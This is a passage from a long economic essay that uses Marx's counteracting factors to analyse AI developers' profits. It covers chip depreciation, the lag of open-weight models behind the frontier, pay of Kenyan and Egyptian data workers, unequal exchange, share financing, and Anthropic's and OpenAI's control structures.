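Such contracts are a bet on the price of compute. Suppose a developer agrees to pay $100 for each unit of capacity for five years. If the market price drops to $60, a rival that waited can undercut it. If demand keeps exceeding supply and the price rises to $140, the developer has an advantage its rivals cannot quickly copy.

### How long AI chips keep their value

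A chip may run for many years but lose most of its value in two or three if newer chips do the same work for much less. Its owner has to guess how long it will earn money and spread the cost over that period. Tully estimates that chips and other computing gear make up about 80% of the cost of a data centre, or roughly $30 billion for a one-gigawatt site. That is $5 billion a year if spread over six years and $10 billion a year if spread over three, so the same data centre can look profitable or unprofitable depending on how long its owner assumes the gear will earn money.

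Li's comparison supports a short useful life for chips. If customers pay for the work done rather than for the chip, and new chips set the price, then an older chip earns only 44% as much per unit of raw power as a new one (1 ÷ 2.25). Newer chips also have more raw power. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, while their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI.

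The argument for a longer chip life is that compute is scarce. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens, the small units of text that models process and developers charge for, is growing faster than supply. While that lasts, customers who cannot get new chips will rent old ones, and older chips can still run smaller models. Higher memory prices also favor keeping old chips, because they make replacements more expensive.

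Both arguments can be right at different times. A shortage delays the loss of value but doesn't prevent it, and the amount of computing power producers sell is already doubling every nine months. If demand for AI slowed, new capacity would keep arriving, and owners of older chips would take several years of losses at once.

The owner of the chips usually bears this loss. Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment in the first half of 2026 because it mostly rents, so its chips are largely the constant capital of companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But a lease that a developer cannot cancel moves the loss to the developer, which keeps paying the old rent for obsolete equipment. A developer that has only promised to spend a certain sum with a cloud company would get more compute for the same money if prices fell. Tully lists service agreements and equipment leases among Anthropic's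 commitments, and says the company has started to buy some of its own chips. It will therefore bear more of the risk itself.

A collapse in the value of chips would not necessarily spread AI more widely. Newcomers could rent data centres cheaply, much as the firms that survive a slump in Grossman's theory earn their surplus on less capital. But a developer with plenty of cash could rent more of them, and Anthropic held $122 billion at the end of June.

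### Whether cheaper compute helps followers or leaders

Algorithmic progress makes it cheaper to imitate a leading model. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, a developer that trains a model four months after the leader can match it with about 55% of the leader's compute, and one that waits seven months needs about 35%. Many followers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Any cloud company can then sell access to the same model, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it.

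Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The follower pays the leader's ordinary price for those answers and avoids some of the research that made them good. The leader can prevent this only by restricting access to its best models, which loses it sales.

backslashN, a user of the forum LessWrong, draws a political conclusion from the low training compute of the Claude models. Many proposals for international agreements on AI rely on governments monitoring large computing clusters, and these would fail if smaller, unmonitored clusters were enough to train powerful models.

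However, some savings are larger for developers who have more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A new model design might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ calculations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 6 at 10¹⁵ calculations and 28 at 10¹⁷, compared with an older type of network.

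If most innovations behave like this, a small developer that copies every published technique still gains less from them than a large one does. The sixfold figure would not reflect this difference, because Ho and colleagues assume that algorithms improve equally at every scale, an assumption they say they lack the data to test.

Leaders also keep their methods secret. Anthropic removed from METR's report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, calling it "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A secret algorithm can earn its owner the extra profit that Marx attributed to the first user of an invention, until rivals discover the method or find one as good.

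The largest developers can then spend what they save on larger models. According to Our World in Data, the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, even though each unit of compute has become more productive. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their share has probably risen since, because spending at Anthropic and OpenAI is growing three- to fourfold a year, while the world's raw capacity is growing only 2.6-fold.

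### The gap between the frontier and its followers

The best test of which effect is stronger is how far followers lag behind the frontier, in time and in cost. The lag determines how long a leader can charge extra for a better model. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $300 million a month above its running costs, until an open-weight rival matches it and that profit disappears. The developer loses $100 million if the lag is three months, but makes $200 million if it is four months and $1.1 billion if it is seven.

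Epoch AI has measured the lag in several ways, some of which appear in its *Open-weight models*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index of overall ability.

| Ability tested | Published | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
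|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Overall (different index) | June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Cyber | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI had earlier measured the overall lag at three months, so it had lengthened slightly by May. The gap in scores on Epoch AI's index also grew, from about 7 points to 8. These changes are too small to show the frontier pulling away, and contrary to Semafor's headline, they do not suggest that followers are catching up. The longer lags in the later rows come from narrower tests, so they are not evidence of a trend.

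The true lead is longer than the table suggests. At the time of the comparison, the best open model scored 51 on that index and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. yaroslavvb's figure shows how long ago a closed model first reached 51, but how long an open model will take to reach 60 is unknown. Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests, which makes followers look closer than they are if they do it more than the leaders.

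These comparisons all leave out unreleased models. Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic can already use it for its own research, but followers cannot distil it because they have no access to it.

The lead looks shorter among the frontier developers. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found the ten best models, from several companies, within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year, a spread of four to five months of progress. A leader with closed rivals that near cannot charge much more than they do, even if open-weight models fall further behind.

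Costs are harder to compare than abilities, but running an efficient open-weight model takes much less hardware than running a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. The frontier developer therefore faces competitors with lower costs for routine work that a cheaper model does well enough.

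Followers still have to pay for their next model, and they earn much less. China's six leading AI firms together take in about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the race depends on "economic staying power". It predicts that Chinese open-weight laboratories will run into funding trouble first, possibly by the end of 2026, and that the effect will show in their models three to nine months later. It also predicts that closed developers will gain from the use of their coding tools, because the feedback helps train the next model. Followers cannot get that feedback from cheaper compute or published algorithms.

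## Fifth factor: foreign trade

Firms can also raise their rate of profit by trading abroad. Imports may cost less than the same goods made at home, and exports let firms produce on a larger scale than the home market allows. Firms in an advanced country may need less labour than their foreign competitors to make the same product, so they can charge more than their own labour is worth and still undercut those competitors.

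In the example economy after AI, suppose imported chips and materials cut c from 90 to 80, and imported food and clothes cut the wage bill from 10 to 9. Workers still add 20 of value, so surplus value rises to 11.

| Change | c | v | s | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Cheaper machines and materials | 80 | 10 | 10 | 11.1% |
| Cheaper necessities | 90 | 9 | 11 | 11.1% |
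| Both | 80 | 9 | 11 | 12.4% |
| Both, and AI then takes over half of the remaining work | 84.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.2% |

In the last row, employers spend the saved wages on machines. This illustrates the reversal Marx expected once trade lets firms expand and mechanise. He adds in *Capital Vol. III Part III* that trade also leads firms to produce more than foreign markets can absorb.

The productivity lead works through prices. Suppose an American firm needs 10 hours of labour for a product that would take 40 hours abroad. If foreign customers pay with goods that took them 30 hours to make, they save 10 hours, and the American firm still gets 30 hours of labour for 10. Marx notes that the excess goes to "a certain class" and not to the country as a whole.

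Marx also thought that capital in the colonies earned more, because industry there used less machinery and employers exploited slaves and other unfree workers harshly. He saw no reason why these profits should not raise the average rate of profit at home, unless a monopoly kept them.

### Imported chips

According to Timcke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, American companies design AI chips, Taiwanese and South Korean companies manufacture them, and workers in Southeast Asia assemble them, with raw materials mostly from Africa and Latin America. Doing all of this in the United States would cost far more, so trade does lower constant capital for AI developers.

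How much of the saving reaches the developers depends on competition among suppliers, which is limited. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make almost all of the specialised memory, which accounts for most of an AI chip's component costs. Timcke argues that the profit ends up with companies that own the designs and control access to customers, while miners and assembly workers get little. The claim about miners and assembly workers is plausible, but Timcke does not measure how the money is divided, and TSMC has bargaining power of its own.

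All American developers can also buy from the same suppliers, so cheap imports raise profits across the industry without giving any one developer a lead.

### What data workers earn

Developers also import labour. Data workers label images and text, rate models' answers and filter out violent or sexual material, usually for outsourcing companies or online platforms. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that outsourced workers in Kenya did such work to make ChatGPT less toxic.

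Three recent surveys provide more complete evidence. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya in December 2025 for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) surveyed 81 people, nearly all in Kenya, for *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, a project with the African Content Moderators Union that ran from August 2024 to March 2025. In *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) report pay figures from 680 people who find tasks on online platforms.

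| Survey | Pay per month | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, Kenya | $200–300 (most common range) | National average $540 |
| Pidoux and colleagues, mostly Kenya | $251–500 (most common range) | National average $590 |
| Raymond and colleagues, Egypt | $59 on average, for 12.3 hours a week | Minimum wage $147 |

In the survey by Wilson and colleagues, about half of the workers put in 40 to 60 hours a week. At 50 hours a week, $250 a month comes to about $1.15 an hour. Two-thirds of the respondents had seen graphic content at work, and 60 of the 134 saw it every day, but they earned no more than the others.

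Pidoux and colleagues found long days and insecure jobs. Of 62 people who gave their actual hours, 38 worked more than eight hours a day, but only 27 of 61 had contracts for days that long. Fifteen of 63 had contracts lasting less than three months, and seven had no contract. Most feared reprisals if they spoke up.

Both Kenyan surveys reached people through workers' organisations, so they probably include more people with complaints than a random sample would. Pidoux and colleagues say their sample is not representative, and 67 of their 81 respondents no longer had jobs. All but three were content moderators and only 21 labelled data, so much of what they describe is work for social media companies. The survey by Wilson and colleagues is closer to AI development, as 120 people labelled data and 51 said they had worked directly for OpenAI, though workers hired through a contractor may also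 say this.

In Egypt, the problem seems to be too little work rather than low hourly pay. Platform workers there earned about $1.22 an hour, more than the national average of $1.01. At that rate, a 40-hour week would bring in about $210 a month, well above the minimum wage. But the supply of tasks is irregular, and the average worker spent only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms. Nearly half had another job, yet three-quarters said they depended on the platforms to pay their bills.

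### Whether the pay is exploitative

The case for data work is that the alternatives are often worse. Wilson and colleagues accept that it provides income where formal jobs are scarce, citing 67% unemployment among young Kenyans. The outsourcing company Sama, which worked for OpenAI and Meta, called itself an "ethical AI company". Pidoux and colleagues report that the research group Fairwork documented a culture of fear there but acknowledged that Sama's managers had committed to improvements. The workers in their project object only to the conditions, not to the work itself.

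Critics answer that a shortage of other jobs is what lets employers pay so little. Wilson and colleagues make this point themselves, and add that layers of subcontractors make it hard to hold anyone responsible. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) places the responsibility with the technology companies. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia in Nairobi, who annotated pornography for eight hours a day and then impersonated AI companions in sexual chats. Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and mental health care. Another group of more than 100 former workers is seeking accountability, according to the Kenyan newspaper The Standard.

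The two sides partly disagree about what "exploitation" means. Suppose a labeller adds $6 of value an hour and is paid $1.50. The rate of exploitation in Marx's sense is 300%, even if the best other job in town pays only $1, so a job can be highly exploitative and still be the worker's best option. None of the surveys measures how much value data workers add, so the actual rate is unknown.

In *Data Workers' Inquiry*, a project in which data workers from 13 countries study their own conditions, Sachenbacher interprets the workers' insecurity as one of Marx's counteracting factors. A worldwide pool of people competing for small tasks keeps wages low and supports profits. This fits the second and fourth factors as well as foreign trade, since the surplus of workers now extends across borders.

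Frontier developers, however, save little from low pay relative to what they spend. If a developer relied on 10,000 data workers earning $250 a month, raising their pay to the Kenyan average of $540 would cost about $35 million a year. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. Even with 100,000 workers, the raise would cost less than 1% of a year's spending at that rate. Developers could therefore afford to pay data workers much more, and low pay is not what would make developers rich.

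The arrangement may not last in its present form either. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported in November that Sama is closing down. AI also produces some of the data. Wilson and colleagues note that about 40% of the text used in the language model Phi-4's initial training came from other AI models.

### Selling AI to the rest of the world

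Larger markets matter more to developers than cheap labour, because a model costs the same to train however many people use it. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $700 million above its running costs from American customers. The developer loses $300 million. If foreign customers bring in another $1.3 billion, it makes $1 billion. Running models also takes a great deal of compute, so Timcke goes too far in treating the cost of serving another user as almost nothing, but developers still gain from scale.

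AI clearly creates a new kind of foreign trade. A company in Brazil once had to hire someone, nearby or remote, to translate contracts or write software. It can now buy the same work done by a model in an American data centre. This trade could also take work from countries that export services, such as the Philippines.

Trade statistics do not report payments for AI models separately, so how much the rest of the world pays is uncertain. If half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion came from abroad, foreign customers paid the company $8.4 billion in three months. About half of Anthropic's revenue goes to cloud companies for compute, and some of that passes to chip designers and their Asian suppliers. Many foreign customers also rent computing services directly from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so much of the money still goes to a few American companies.

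Poor countries add little to these sums because wages there also limit what customers will pay for AI. A system that does half the work of an American clerk earning $40,000 a year is worth up to about $1,670 a month to the employer. If it does half the work of a Kenyan earning the average wage of $540 a month, it is worth at most $270. Most of the revenue is therefore likely to come from rich countries, whose governments are also better able to pay for alternatives.

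### Unequal exchange

The economist Arghiri Emmanuel argued that poor countries lose from trade even when nobody cheats them. Capital moves between countries, so rates of profit tend to equalise, but workers mostly cannot move, so wages do not. Suppose two countries each make a product that takes $50 of materials and 10 hours of work. Wages are $10 an hour in one and $1 in the other, and producers in both earn a 20% profit.

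| | Materials | Wages | Price with 20% profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-wage country | $50 | $100 | $180 |
| Low-wage country | $50 | $10 | $72 |

The low-wage country must export 2.5 units to pay for one imported unit, so it exchanges 25 hours of labour for 10. Whoever buys its products benefits from their low price. If its wage rose to $5, the price would be $120 and it would need to export only 1.5 units.

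Timcke applies this to AI in three areas: data annotation, hardware manufacturing, and text written by people around the world, which developers use for training without paying. Timcke also cites an estimate by Jason Hickel and colleagues that rich countries gain $2.2 trillion a year from unequal exchange. That figure covers all trade, most of which has nothing to do with AI.

Critics of Emmanuel dispute the assumption that workers in both countries are equally productive. The French economist Charles Bettelheim, who debated the theory with Emmanuel, argued that low wages largely reflect less developed industry. Workers in rich countries may even be more exploited in Marx's sense, because they produce so much more than they are paid. Most non-Marxist economists add that trade can benefit both sides even if one gives more hours of labor than the other, since the low-wage country might need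 more than 25 hours to make the imported product itself.

Data annotation fits Emmanuel's theory best, because people in different countries can do the same task on the same platform. An Egyptian respondent told Raymond and colleagues that tasks paying $20 in Egypt pay $450 abroad. This is one person's account, but the platforms could easily check it against their records. Hardware fits less well, since Taiwan's chipmakers have skills that few others can match. The argument about unpaid text is also weak as a claim about countries. By Timcke's own figures, 60–70% of training data is in English, and developers have mostly not paid American and British writers for their text either.

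Even where the theory holds, it does not explain why particular developers would pull ahead, because any AI company can buy cheap annotation, including the makers of rival open-weight models.

### The end of catch-up growth

Poor countries may have more to lose if AI replaces their workers altogether. For the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. These countries have many workers and little equipment, so each additional machine adds a lot to output. Trammell and Patel credit the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz with pointing out in 2021 that this advantage disappears once capital can replace labour.

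In a simple model, output per person is the square root of capital per person as long as production needs workers. Once machines do all the work, each unit of capital yields half a unit of output a year in any country.

| | Capital per person | Output with workers | Return on extra capital | Output with full automation | Return on extra capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 100 | 10 | 5% | 50 | 50% |
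| Poor country | 4 | 2 | 25% | 2 | 50% |

When production needs workers, an investor earns five times as much on an extra machine in the poor country, so investors have a reason to move capital there. With full automation, the return is the same everywhere, and the gap in output grows from fivefold to 25-fold, the same as the gap in capital. If both countries then save the same share of their income, the gap never closes.

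Investors could still build automated factories in poor countries, but the profit would go to the owners, who would mostly live elsewhere. Taxing it would be hard if, as Trammell and Patel expect, capital becomes even more mobile when it no longer needs skilled workers nearby. Countries with important natural resources could do better, and American companies already build data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own much of what poor countries have, including about half in South Africa.

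The argument assumes full automation, and AI that helps workers without replacing them would have the opposite effect. A nurse in a rural clinic who can consult a good diagnostic model may gain more from it than a nurse in a hospital full of specialists. Timcke also sees an opportunity for African developers, who know local languages and institutions better than Western companies do. But partial automation can also do harm. Liu, in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, cites the economist Dani Rodrik's argument that robots already make it harder for poor countries to develop through factory jobs, because rich countries can keep their automated factories at home.

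If catch-up growth ends, the countries that already own the most capital gain the most. That would concentrate wealth in a few countries, but the wealth would go to owners of all kinds of capital, not only to shareholders of AI developers.

### What limits a national lead

The United States is far ahead in AI investment and compute. According to Timcke, its private AI investment reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 83% of the world total and more than 23 times China's. These figures exclude state funding, so they understate China's spending. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters known to Epoch AI, and China had 15%. Wilson and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency projection that the United States will receive more than half of all data-centre investment over the next five years.

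In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best chips are less energy-efficient.

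Export controls explain part of this gap. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. The controls slow Chinese competitors, but they also reduce American chipmakers' sales and protect Chinese chipmakers from some foreign competition at home. Timcke recalls that Britain's attempts to block exports of industrial technology did not stop the United States from industrialising. But SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is still several generations behind TSMC despite heavy state investment.

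Less compute does not make models proportionally worse. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer with 7% of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in about 18 months. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are only a few months behind the leading models. Chinese companies can use more than one site, developers seldom devote a whole site to one training run, and distillation narrows the gap further.

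Open-weight models weaken the American trade position more than any other Chinese product. A bank in Indonesia that runs one on its own computers pays nothing to an American developer. It still has to import the chips, so part of the money goes to Nvidia and its suppliers instead of model developers. Timcke notes that adapting open models is much cheaper than training new ones, but leaves poorer countries dependent on foreign models.

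The Chinese state also subsidises compute. Beijing, Shanghai and other cities issue vouchers that cover 30% to 60% of AI training costs. A voucher for half the cost saves a company about as much as five months of algorithmic progress would. The national programme Eastern Data, Western Computing moves computing work from the coast to inland regions with plenty of energy. These policies aim more to get AI into factories and public offices than to build the best possible model. They may also be wasteful. Xi Jinping warned officials in 2025 that not every province needs its own AI industry, and Timcke sees a risk of the overcapacity and debt that followed similar competition in solar panels and electric cars.

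Smaller countries have fewer options. Several African governments want to tax the digital services of foreign companies, and India, Brazil and South Africa have introduced or proposed rules requiring companies to store data locally. Both kinds of measure could provoke trade retaliation. Timcke suggests that African countries pool money for shared data centres, but few such plans have made much progress.

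Competition among American firms can be enough to limit any one of them. A German company that finds Anthropic too expensive can switch to OpenAI or Google. Anthropic then loses the export revenue, although it still goes to the United States.

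## Sixth factor: share capital

American developers can outspend their foreign rivals largely because their investors don't demand much profit yet. Marx described railway shareholders who similarly accepted modest dividends. According to *Capital Vol. III Part III*, railway companies therefore don't take part in the equalisation of profit rates.

In Marx's theory, a railway yields little surplus value of its own because it has so much constant capital per worker. To earn the average rate of profit, it would have to charge fares high enough to draw surplus value from the firms that use it. If its shareholders accept a lower return, fares stay low and those firms keep that surplus value.

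The example economy after AI has a profit of 10 on a capital of 100. Suppose patient investors own 40 of that capital.

| Return the patient investors accept | Their profit on 40 | Profit left for the other 60 | Rate on the other 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the average) | 4 | 6 | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 8 | 13.3% |
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 16.7% |
| −5% | −2 | 12 | 20% |
| 20% | 8 | 2 | 3.3% |

Total profit is 10 in every row, so patient investors change only how it is divided. When they accept 5%, other capitalists earn 13.3% and act on that rate, although the average over all capital is still 10%. If the patient investors lose 5%, everyone else earns 20%, as much as before AI. But if they later collect 20%, everyone else earns only 3.3%.

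Interest on an ordinary loan comes out of the borrower's profit, so in Marx's account the loan only divides that profit differently and does not counteract the fall in the rate of profit. According to Chapter 27 of *Capital Vol. III Part V*, shares matter more because companies whose owners accept "bare interest" can go ahead with projects that would be impossible if they had to earn the average rate of profit. These tend to be the projects with the most constant capital, and data centres fit that description well.

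### What AI investors expect

Railway shareholders were content with a low return, whereas AI investors accept one now because they expect a high one later. Anthropic's share price shows how much they expect. The company put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the total, into a charitable fund (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). That implies about 17 billion shares in all, worth about $1.5 trillion at the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

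Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was 11% of its $16.8 billion revenue, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, its annual profit would be $7.4 billion, or 0.5% of its $1.5 trillion market value. Shareholders will not receive this profit in cash, because the company does not plan to pay dividends. To earn 5% on its market value, Anthropic would need a profit of $75 billion a year, more than its entire annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

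Waiting also raises the return investors eventually need. An investor who wants 10% a year but receives nothing for five years then needs 16% a year on the original sum. For now, the gain from the sixth factor goes mostly to the firms and households that buy AI for less than it would cost if investors demanded a normal profit. If investors are right about the future, developers will recover that gain through higher prices or much larger sales. Otherwise, customers keep it and shareholders bear the loss.

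### Borrowing and circular financing

Shares suit a business that may take years to make a profit, because shareholders cannot demand their money back from the company. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November. If its compute spending kept quadrupling every year and it had no revenue, that sum would last a little over a year.

A company that borrows has to pay interest whether or not its AI sells. Roberts describes how the largest cloud companies first used their own profits, then invested in each other and in AI developers, then borrowed from banks and private credit funds. More recently they have turned to the stock market, where Google's parent Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion in its first share offering in more than two decades.

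Borrowing magnifies both gains and losses. Suppose a company builds a data centre with 10 of its own money and 90 borrowed at 5%. If the data centre earns 8%, the company keeps 3.5 after interest, a return of 35% on its own money. If it earns 3%, the company loses 1.5 a year and uses up its 10 in under seven years.

Roberts estimates that the cloud companies would need an extra $2 to $5 trillion of revenue a year to earn 10% on their AI investment, compared with total revenue of $1.5 trillion today. The estimate depends on how much equipment they build and how long it lasts. Equipment that lasts six years has to bring in about 27% of its cost each year, 17% to replace it and 10% as profit. Extra revenue of $2 trillion a year would therefore pay for about $7.5 trillion of equipment, or $4.6 trillion if it lasts only three years. The companies may well build less, and so need proportionately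 less revenue, since Roberts also cites a JP Morgan finding that more than 60% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2027 is not yet under construction.

Critics worry most about circular financing, in which suppliers invest in their own customers. In Roberts's example, Microsoft orders $100 billion of hardware from Nvidia and other chipmakers, which use the cash to buy a stake in OpenAI. OpenAI then spends the money on computing capacity from Microsoft. Microsoft and the chipmakers have all booked revenue, but no money has come in from outside the group.

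The data centre in this example is real, and OpenAI can use it to serve paying customers. If those customers pay enough, the arrangement works much like a car maker lending money to car buyers. If they don't, the chipmakers lose orders and their stake in OpenAI loses value.

Anthropic has similar arrangements on a smaller scale. Broadcom supplies it with computing equipment, offers to finance some of the payments and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November, according to Zinner. Google, another supplier, bought about $10 billion, which halved the $20 billion in further financing that Anthropic could request from it. The two purchases cover roughly one quarter of Anthropic's compute spending. Customers paid the company $16.8 billion in the third quarter, so its sales do not depend mainly on money from suppliers.

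### Whether the share prices are justified

Marx called shares "fictitious capital" because they are claims on the profit a factory may earn, while the factory itself exists only once. Chapter 29 of *Capital Vol. III Part V* explains how the price of shares can move separately from the factory. A share that originally cost £100 and now pays £10 a year sells for £200 when the interest rate is 5%, even if the company owns no more machines than before. If the interest rate rises to 10%, the price falls to £100.

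Shares in companies that will earn their profits later are even more sensitive to interest rates. If a company will earn nothing for five years and £10 a year after that, its shares are worth £157 today at an interest rate of 5%, but only £62 at 10%. Doubling the rate cuts the price by 60%, compared with 50% for a company that already earns £10 a year.

Timcke argues that AI valuations are fictitious capital in this sense. OpenAI's valuation of $300 billion in 2025 was 25 times its annual revenue, and Anthropic's $61 billion was about 12 times. In Timcke's view, capital flows into such claims because productive investment is no longer profitable enough. Timcke expects mergers, a crash, or the transformation of AI into a utility with regulated returns. As a utility, AI would come closest to Marx's railways, with modest dividends for shareholders and low prices for customers. Roberts calls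 the boom a bubble and compares it to the railway mania of the 1870s and the dot-com boom, which collapsed before the technology brought widespread benefits.

The main argument against a bubble is revenue growth, which at Anthropic was about 14-fold in a year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company's operating loss shrank from $2.1 billion in the first half of 2025 to $693 million in the first half of 2026, and that its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash after using $1.5 billion the year before. Mowshowitz considers the company profitable and notes that it has spent only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. Roberts puts Anthropic's cash burn in 2025 at $3 billion, so the turnaround was quick.

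Better finances do not show that the price is right. At a profit margin of 25%, Anthropic would need revenue of $300 billion a year to earn 5% on $1.5 trillion. Revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter. It would reach $300 billion after four more quarters at that rate, or in about four years at 10% a quarter. The margin is also well below 25%. It fell from 19% in the second quarter to 11% in the third, and both figures exclude the shares that Anthropic gives its employees, which dilute other shareholders. Investors have also become more optimistic, since they now pay about 22 times annual revenue, up from the 12 times that Timcke already thought speculative.

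Investors had doubts in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite fell by 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported, and chip stocks fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Anthropic still sold its shares at $83 two weeks later. They traded near that price again on 20 November, but by 4 December they stood about 45% above it, according to Fortune. Swings this large are to be expected when a price depends on profits many years away, and they are poor evidence for either side.

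Marx thought a collapse in the price of paper claims made a country no poorer unless production also stopped. An AI crash might stop production, because technology investment accounts for 93% of recent US growth, according to Roberts. He also cites an estimate by the economist Gita Gopinath that a crash like the one that ended the dot-com boom would erase $20 trillion of American household wealth. Marx adds that falling prices are a "potent means of centralising fortunes", because people who have to sell do so cheaply to those with cash. A crash could therefore leave fewer owners in control of AI than today.

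### Who controls the companies

Marx says little about power in discussing the sixth factor, but he covers it at length in his chapter on credit and share companies. In such a company, the manager handles other people's capital, and the owners come to only supply money. Marx called this "private production without the control of private property" and expected it to create a new financial aristocracy. He also saw it as a step towards common ownership, since it already made large-scale production a joint undertaking.

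Engels inserted the example of the United Alkali Trust, a single company that put the whole British alkali industry under one management. The owners of more than thirty plants exchanged them for shares worth about £5 million, and the public could buy another £1 million.

Anthropic's founders control a larger share of the company than they own. Its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed with US regulators before going public, describes five classes of shares.

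| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects most of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
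| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Each co-founder also has about 240 million Class A shares, so the seven together own about 10% of the company. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote. Lichtenberg explains that if a majority of them cannot agree, their special share votes in the same proportions as the public. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

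The trust is meant to limit the founders. It elects four of the seven directors, and its trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, have no financial interest in the company. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*) that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Frazier also found no explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model.

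A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls OpenAI. It owns 26% of the company and appoints and removes every director. In their commentary *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy and Aguilar (2026) write that the foundation would keep this power even if it sold its whole stake, because the power comes from a special share. An agreement with California's attorney general also lets the foundation's safety committee stop the release of a model.

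Critics doubt that the foundation is independent. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), from a campaign site, counts only two foundation directors, out of 11, who do not also sit on the company's board. In ordinary cases, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's history also shows that a board with full legal power over an AI company can still lose if employees and investors oppose it. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure.

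SpaceX, which has its own AI division, has no comparable trust or charity. Associated Press' *A look at the SpaceX IPO by the numbers* (2026) puts Elon Musk's voting power at 82.4%, mostly because he owns more than 90% of a class of shares with ten votes each.

Investors seem willing to give up control. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that since 1980, shares in such technology companies have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. The higher returns may only mean that founders of the most promising companies can demand the most control.

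Control is likely to last longer than investors' willingness to accept low profits. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%, and the trust's share has no end date. Even if shareholders eventually insisted on high profits, they could not vote the founders out.

### Who owns the shares

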